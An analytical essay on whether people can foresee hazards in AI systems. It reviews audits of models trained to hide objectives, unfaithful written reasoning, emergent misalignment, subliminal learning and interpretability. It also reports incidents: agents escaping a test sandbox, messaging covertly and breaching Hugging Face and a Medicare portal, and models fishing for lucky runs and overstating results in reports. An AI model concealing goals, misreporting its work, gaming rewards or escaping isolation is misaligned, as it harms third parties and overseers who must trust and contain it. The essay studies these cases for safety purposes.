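A model's correct description of itself also doesn't prove that the description came from its internal states, because the model could have inferred it from information about similar models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the report and the decision depend on the same internal computation. This would combine the report test with the reading test.

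### Searching for a hidden objective

The problem is harder when a model's training discourages it from reporting. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, an automated grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

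This shows that outsiders can sometimes find what a model does not disclose, but four teams and one model are a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests or writing code that passes a test by containing the expected answers. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right.

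The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by getting the model to continue raw text instead of replying as an assistant, which can bring out information the model has learned to leave out of conversation. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity were less effective, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have.

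Reading a model's internals helped in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In 16 attempts, the investigator found this once by conversation and 14 times with a tool that describes internal activity in words. But in another case, where a model faked its way through coding tests, the investigator missed the behavior. A tool that reads internals had picked out signs of programming problems and their input and output formats, but the investigator asked some general questions about puzzles. It had a relevant fact and did not see what it meant, much like NASA's engineers with the O-rings.

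These figures could be too high or too low for real systems. Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A real tester would also have no answer key to show which of the ten guesses was right. On the other hand, few developers deliberately train a model to resist questioning.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behavior, and trained a single add-on to make any version describe its own behavior. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on and 53% of the time with the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues now report nearly the same rate, 58.0%, for their tool.

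Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model from the 2025 audit, which had 52 behaviors that served its hidden objective. In answers to 100 general questions, the replica admitted to two of these behaviors without the add-on. With it, the replica admitted to 16 but never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. A tester would have learned about many odd behaviors but not what they had in common.

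### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read that too. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. A hint might be a remark that a professor favors answer C, or what looks like a leaked answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it and the model passed the use test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

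Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. The rates of acknowledging a hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some models therefore do much better than the two from 2025, but the exact numbers depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

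Which text the tester reads also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared models' reasoning with the answers they gave users in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the answer in a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint and the answer did not. The figure was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in Young's other study. A tester who read only that model's answers would have seen no sign of the hint in most of these cases, although the information was in the reasoning.

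In another 11.8% of cases, neither text contained any of the words. This figure is rough, because a model may have described a hint in different words, and some of the wrong answers may have been mistakes that happened to match the hint. But if a hint did change the answer, only the reading test could detect it.

In the worst case Chen and colleagues found, models had learned to exploit a hint because it earned them a reward, and their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for AI-designed systems because a model that designs pumps may well have learned from automated scores. If it had learned to score well in a thirty-day simulation by using a seal that fails later, its reasoning might not mention doing so.

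### Knowledge split among agents

Companies increasingly divide tasks among groups of AI agents. The pieces of a warning can then be spread across several agents rather than held in one model, as they were spread across different engineers on Apollo 13. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces a test of this called HiddenBench, which consists of 65 hidden-profile tasks with the facts divided among the agents.

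In one task, four agents must choose among a hill, a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge. All four know that the city's hotels have supplies and that the town offers shelter. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire is blocking the truck. The hill is the right choice, but seeing what is wrong with either the bridge or the tunnel requires combining two agents' facts.

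Li and colleagues first checked three tasks with people and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then ran all 65 tasks on 15 models. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Who made the choice | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (3 tasks) | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (3 tasks) | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models (65 tasks) | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

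Discussion helped the agents, but they remained far less accurate than a single agent given all the facts. Like Stasser and Titus's students, they tended to settle early on whatever the shared facts supported. Telling the GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information raised their accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one, although groups of six did better than groups of five.

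The agents had little trouble using the facts once they had them. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion. This rose to 92.6% when a program put everything each agent knew into that agent's first message. The groups chose correctly 80.0% of the time under a much lighter rule, which required each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong.

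Newer models have the same weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, found that groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents solved 43% of the tasks after an ordinary discussion and 95% when every agent had all the facts. The researchers then added a program to manage the discussion. It can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned, or have an agent challenge the leading answer. With this program, the DeepSeek groups solved every task, and the average share of tasks solved across 12 models rose from 26% to 83%.

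A company with AI designers could use such rules more easily than General Motors could have, because it can copy every agent's notes into one place without anyone having to remember or volunteer anything. But the town and tunnel task has only eleven facts, while a real design might have thousands, and the two that matter could be as easy to overlook as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

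### Unread records and inaccurate reports

AI agents also write far more than people can read. If each piece of reasoning in Young's 10,506 cases was 1,500 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,050 hours, or six months of full-time work, to read them all. Young instead had a program search for words such as "professor" and "leaked", which was possible because Young knew what the hints were. A tester looking for an unknown hazard does not know which words to search for.

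The tester could have another AI read the record, but that AI might not understand what it found. One of the models in AuditBench became more excitable as a conversation went on. The AI investigator had summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the behavior for flattery. This is step 4 on the scale, where a record contains the fact but nobody has understood it.

Most people would rather read a short report by the AI, but the report can be wrong. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better way of training AI models. Neither came close to a method that people had recently developed, but both wrote reports that made their results look better than they were.

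When the models were struggling, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look good. If a useless method has an even chance of beating the standard one in a single run, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five runs (1 − 0.5⁵). Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

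The reports also overstated how original the methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorized from its training data. Its report did not mention that method, although the model had searched for the method's name in the code it was given.

Epoch AI's researchers could establish all this because they had the full transcripts and knew enough to be suspicious. Someone who read only the reports would have missed information that the models had written down and acted on. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. A model may also withhold information deliberately, as people do.

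An inaccurate report can do more harm than an unread record, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. NASA's top reviewers had a similar problem with two-page summaries of the booster engineers' work, but the engineers believed what the summaries said. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using the AI. A pump maker would lose much of that benefit too if it had to retest every seal because it could not rely on the AI's explanation for choosing them.

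## Hazards in AI-built systems that neither people nor the AI knew

The reports that Epoch AI checked were misleading, but the full transcripts showed what the models had done. Some designs, however, have no record of why they work, because the process that produced them did not involve finding out why.

A pump maker could use a language model that reasons that some solvents attack some polymers, compares the candidates and chooses one. A tester could then ask for its reasons, though the answer might be incomplete. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can report only a small part of what they process. The pump maker could instead use a search program that generates thousands of random valves, scores each in a simulation, makes small changes to the best ones and scores those. Such a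 program stores designs and scores but never works out why one valve did better than another, so the tester would have no reasons to ask about.

Training a neural network is more like the second method. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights so that its outputs score better, without recording a reason for any adjustment. A trained model may be able to reason about pumps, but its own weights were not set by that kind of reasoning.

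### Thompson's evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early design of this kind, which Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented at a conference in 1996. He wanted a circuit that would put out a steady 0 volts for a 1 kHz tone and 5 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse. He used a chip with a 64-by-64 grid of cells that a computer can reconfigure, and limited the circuit to a 10-by-10 corner. The task would have been trivial with a clock, but the circuit had none. It had to measure the length of waves that lasted about 100,000 times longer than a cell takes to react, which many people thought was impossible.

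A string of 1,800 bits specified what each cell did and which neighbors it took input from. The program started with fifty random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the output differed between the two frequencies. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating strings, favoring those with high scores. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while he worked on another project.

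Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program held each cell's output constant in turn, and left it that way if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of those had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant badly degraded performance, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

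The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. During the run, the chip had stayed within five degrees of 31.2°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one tone became unsteady. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there. He did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he recognized that the circuit might depend on tiny differences between nominally identical chips.

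Before Thompson's analysis, no one knew that the unconnected cells mattered, and the program's files did not record it. No one could have derived it from the 1,800 bits alone, because it also depended on the physics of that piece of silicon. A tester who drew a diagram from the bits would have concluded that the unconnected cells were irrelevant. This puts the fact at step 5 of the scale, where no one had the knowledge.

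The temperature problem was easier to foresee. Thompson was not surprised by it, because the circuit could keep time only by the natural behavior of its parts, which changes with heat. Anyone who knew the circuit had no clock could have suggested testing it in a hot room.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then unexpectedly gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

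Training on material other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

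Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four models that anyone can download. They trained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight general questions thirty times each and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time.

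There is unusually good evidence that people did not foresee this result. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. The experts made their predictions without knowing the outcome, so the predictions are free of hindsight bias, unlike the conclusions of an accident inquiry. The survey cannot rule out that someone suspected it.

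It is less clear whether GPT-4o itself contained a warning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward. The model therefore held some relevant information before that training. But nothing suggests that it used this information, so this is not latent knowledge. Researchers would presumably need results from other training runs to interpret the activity.

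Wang and colleagues soon offered a partial explanation. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad answers, and found that several patterns associated with unsavory characters had become stronger. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona", made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. On this account, the bad examples bring out a character that the model had already learned from its original training text. Training on just 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of the insecure code.

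A model can misbehave in only one subject, but ordinary training tends not to produce such models. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an online account of the research that included the survey, describes producing them by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behavior on other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The research found that the broadly malicious solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

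Vetter and colleagues call the mechanism "poorly understood". They raised one model's misalignment rate to 62% by strengthening a single pattern, but training on human-written web pages that activated such patterns did not reliably make models misaligned.

Measuring the effect is also difficult. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on a harmless dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were graded as misaligned, more than the 4% another team had found with insecure code. Either harmless data can cause the problem too, or the grading is too broad. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate depends on the grader, the cutoff and the questions. But loose grading cannot explain most of what Vetter and colleagues found, because they graded the models trained on good advice in the same way.

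### Preferences passed on through numbers

The second surprise, also from 2025, is *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals.

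In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Before training, the model's answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure rose as high as 50.4%.

The effect depended heavily on how Nief and colleagues trained and questioned the student. They used LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized set and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions, which identified the model as Qwen during training. When the researchers changed the name to ChatGPT for the questions, the figure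 fell from 50.4% to 19.9%, and without any instructions it fell to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which should ease worries about hidden traits spreading from model to model. But this fragility also means that tests can miss a trait. Wolves appeared in half of the student's answers when it was given the instructions it was trained with, but a tester who left those instructions out would have seen little sign of wolves.

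*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers written by a teacher model. Telling the teacher to love wolves shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns nearly the same shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

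The researchers' account also makes predictions. They tested sixteen animals on Qwen, and adding the shift directly did not change the model's preference for four of them. Students did not learn to prefer those four from numbers either. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

### How well Downer's conditions fit

Epistemic accidents result from false but well-founded beliefs. Downer expects them where designs are new, service records are short and existing theory determines what testers look for. Language models seem to meet all three conditions, although the two surprises emerged in experiments, not accidents.

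Subliminal learning is the clearest example of theory shaping the tests. The researchers had removed everything from the data except numbers and the punctuation between them. A company that expected text to teach a model only through its meaning would have considered such data safe. The stripped data resembles the sterile soil in the bacterium tests.

Experience with one model may not apply to another. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen and Google's Gemma but not in Meta's Llama 3.1, so Qwen's users might have learned nothing about it from years of experience with Llama. Vetter and colleagues, however, produced emergent misalignment in models from all three families, which fits Downer's prediction that such failures recur.

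### The price of finding out

A developer can copy a model exactly, retrain a hundred copies on different data and discard the bad ones, whereas Boeing could not have made a hundred copies of a 19-year-old airliner to take apart. In one study, Vetter and colleagues compared 24 retrained versions.

The developer also has the model's weights, the training data and the training program, which together largely determine the result. A perfect reasoner, as in Halpern and Moses's logic, would therefore already know about emergent misalignment, but no real person could work it out that way. The practical way to find out is to run the training, so it makes sense to treat the hazard as an unknown unknown until someone has done so. The same was true of the Therac-25's timing fault, which followed from code the manufacturer had on file.

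Training a model can be cheap, but the amount of testing needed to find a hazard depends on how often the behavior appears. If a fifth of a model's answers to general questions are malicious, twenty answers have about a 99% chance of including at least one malicious answer (1 − 0.8²⁰). If a behavior appears once in 10,000 answers, a tester would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it, and would have to ask the right sort of question under the right instructions. Asking a coding assistant what it would do as ruler of the world takes almost no effort, but the experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment would have had little reason to ask.

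Researchers are now trying to make the search for these hazards less dependent on luck. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that tries to predict misbehavior from the training data.

Copying an AI helps much less when the hazard depends on the physical world. Thompson proposed testing each evolved circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, but admitted he could not cover every combination of conditions. If an AI chooses the seal for a pump, a thousand copies of the AI will not reveal that the seal's polymer swells after forty days unless somebody has data on the swelling.

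### Reading single neurons

Testers could look inside a model to decide where to start. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that combines numbers from earlier parts of the network into a single positive or negative number. Researchers had long thought that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

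In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had started that project, argued that the pessimism was mistaken. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that, in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, about 90% of these outputs have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

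Two other studies support the general claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, gave another model short descriptions of neurons. From these, the model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Individual facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

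Even if testers understood each neuron in a model, they would still have to work out what the neurons do together. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Those 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most of the pairs probably don't matter, but someone has to find out which ones do. In Perrow's normal accidents, people know every part but miss a dangerous combination. More readable neurons might therefore reduce testers' false beliefs about the parts without reducing the number of interactions they fail to foresee.

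Thompson had this problem with only 100 cells, even though he could read every cell's settings. Some cells had so little effect individually that his program failed to detect it, but holding all of those cells constant together noticeably harmed the circuit.

Inspection is most promising once training has finished. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models that researchers had deliberately given emergent misalignment or subliminally learned traits. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates internal activity into sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed that the model sometimes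 believed it was being tested without saying so. These tools find information that a model already holds, so they cannot reveal a consequence the model has never represented, such as how next month's training data will change it.

Testers may not be able to predict how a component will affect a model's behavior, even when its label is correct. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 patterns of activity in each model, mostly because their descriptions sounded relevant, such as manipulation or requests to ignore safety rules. Only 20% caused misalignment when strengthened. The patterns that had changed most during the harmful training were no more likely to cause it than the others, so the researchers had to strengthen each one and see how the model answered.

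## What AI developers knew before and after their systems misbehaved

Researchers found emergent misalignment and subliminal learning in experiments. AI companies have also had real incidents, in which a model did something harmful or unauthorized that nobody at the company intended. Reports of these incidents often merge the question of whether anyone knew of the hazard beforehand with the question of whom the company told afterwards, and how soon. Only the first question decides where the incident falls on the scale from a hazard someone understood (step 1) to a hazard no one knew of (step 5). How quickly a company admits an accident doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen it. But what the company discloses after one incident affects what other people can know before the next.

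### A flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) soon explained what had gone wrong.

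The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users as an extra reward in training, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several people had partial warning of the problem before launch. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts who tried the update thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The tests it did run generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results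 against the experts' impressions and launched the update.

This fits step 2, because the experts had noticed a change in behavior without recognizing the danger. It arguably also fits step 3 if the people who worried about sycophancy and the people who disliked the tone never shared their observations with each other. The experts' remarks reached the decision-makers, so communicating them better would have helped little.

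Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision, but this is easier to see in hindsight. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if someone found most of them slightly off, the same comment about this one was weak evidence against it. The lack of a test for the problem is a more serious failing. OpenAI could have counted how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, as Blandfort and Pawar later did with other models, and weighed that number against the good results.

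### Before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it to leave one another messages.

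OpenAI later published a technical report with unusually precise dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to |
| June 27 | After an automatic alert, responders found that ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way through the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
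| July 5 | Responders found evidence of an administrator-level takeover of Artifactory and took it offline |
| July 7 | The tests resumed, with some of Artifactory's weaknesses blocked |
| July 20 | Staff connected their agents with a breach that Hugging Face had announced on July 16 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. In early July, according to OpenAI, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for handling incidents. By then the first team had known about the behavior for about forty days. This looks like structural secrecy, although OpenAI is still reviewing its response to such incidents and its account may change.

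The breach belongs at step 2. People at OpenAI knew that agents were escaping and cooperating, but there is no good evidence that any of them expected an attack on another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert was a strong warning even without hindsight, because the responders had already worked out what the agents were doing. In that respect it resembles Applegate's memo about the DC-10 door more than Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings.

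One of the flaws that the agents used to get out in July was new to everyone, which would put that detail at step 5. But as with the Therac-25, nobody needed to know the exact flaw to foresee the danger. Agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken control of Artifactory in June, which was reason enough to expect that they would find another way out.

Another important fact was at step 4, meaning that it was in records nobody had understood. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs, including the models' written reasoning. It found that during one training run, the main model involved had increasingly learned to probe and exploit its surroundings when its tools did not work, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In another case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the program was stored,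 copied it and received full credit. OpenAI got better at finding such behavior only once it knew what to look for.

The test also encouraged cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Someone who knew that many tasks might be impossible, and that training had made the model unusually persistent, could have expected trouble.

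### What METR could check

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the breach at the company for six days while its own inquiry was still under way. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks, so anyone who had read it at the time would have had ample warning.

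The investigation is much less useful for finding out what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI limited it to June 26 to July 13, which left out what the internal team saw in May. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response and how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and acknowledges that a full inquiry might take months. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) adds that the three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was not part of their task.

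According to a footnote in METR's report, several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. The behavior may therefore have been widely known at OpenAI before the breach, but the researchers said this after the breach, and some of them may have learned it from the company's own investigation.

METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR's three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. OpenAI also gave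 the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

An earlier incident, on June 19, 2026, took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

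Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the 92 days the news took to reach his office. The reasons for the delay changed during that time.

For up to 54 days, apparently no person noticed the breach. OpenAI had the agent's actions on file, but its security team documented the incident only after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had done so by August 12. The Australian government did not know about the breach for the next 29 days. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day during a routine check, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

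The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI knew that an outsider could run commands on the portal's server, while the agency that could have fixed the flaw did not know. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have handled its response better. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have shortened the 54 days, because OpenAI's staff had not yet noticed the hack. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, commented publicly on the Hugging Face breach. The agent had hacked the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but neither the directorate nor, it seems, anyone at OpenAI knew.

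All of this concerns what people knew afterwards, and the public evidence is not enough to place what they knew before on the scale. Services Australia did not confirm the flaw in its portal until September 15, so its security team had probably not known of it, but a contractor or another hacker might have. The other half of the hazard was an agent that would break into a website when it could not get what it was looking for. About three weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team had seen agents get onto the internet against the rules, but it is unclear whether the people running this agent had heard about that. Depending on who knew of each half of the hazard, the case could belong almost anywhere from step 2 to step 5.

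### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's July 21 announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on AI agents, which missed some of the relevant ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and found no further cases as serious as the first four.

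In all four incidents, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. A tester could have discovered this by trying to load a web page from inside the test. From January, Anthropic's files contained a transcript of a break-in at a real organization, so the hazard was at step 4 for any later test with the same fault. The January incident could have been at step 5, if nobody knew about the connection, or at step 3, if one person knew the network settings and another knew what Claude's instructions said.

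A third account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on October 9. It describes less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency involved.

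Anthropic said the actions had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the four earlier incidents. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are decent reasons, but without the names most outsiders can't check how small the impact was. Calling the actions "unintended" also doesn't establish whether anyone expected them. If the people who set Claude its task knew that it could submit forms on live websites, the case of the sensitive form would be at step 2, but there is too little public evidence to say.

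Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the companies that had them. The companies chose which records to search and what to publish, and in OpenAI's case outside lawyers helped with the response. The Australian documents are the main exception, but they are much better evidence about the government's delays than about OpenAI's. The cases are also very few, and the companies found many of them by looking for particular signs after another incident, so the cases cannot show how often AI developers know of a hazard in advance.

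These cases are also an imperfect guide to AI-designed systems. Training shaped the models' behavior in ways nobody had planned, but people chose the tests, the rewards and the network settings, and a tester could have asked them whether the agents had ever escaped. If an AI had largely designed the system, there might be no such team to ask.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside testers depend on employees who will answer their questions. METR's investigators could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request it. They then talked at some length with nine researchers to understand what they had received.

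Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was the technical contact for METR. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

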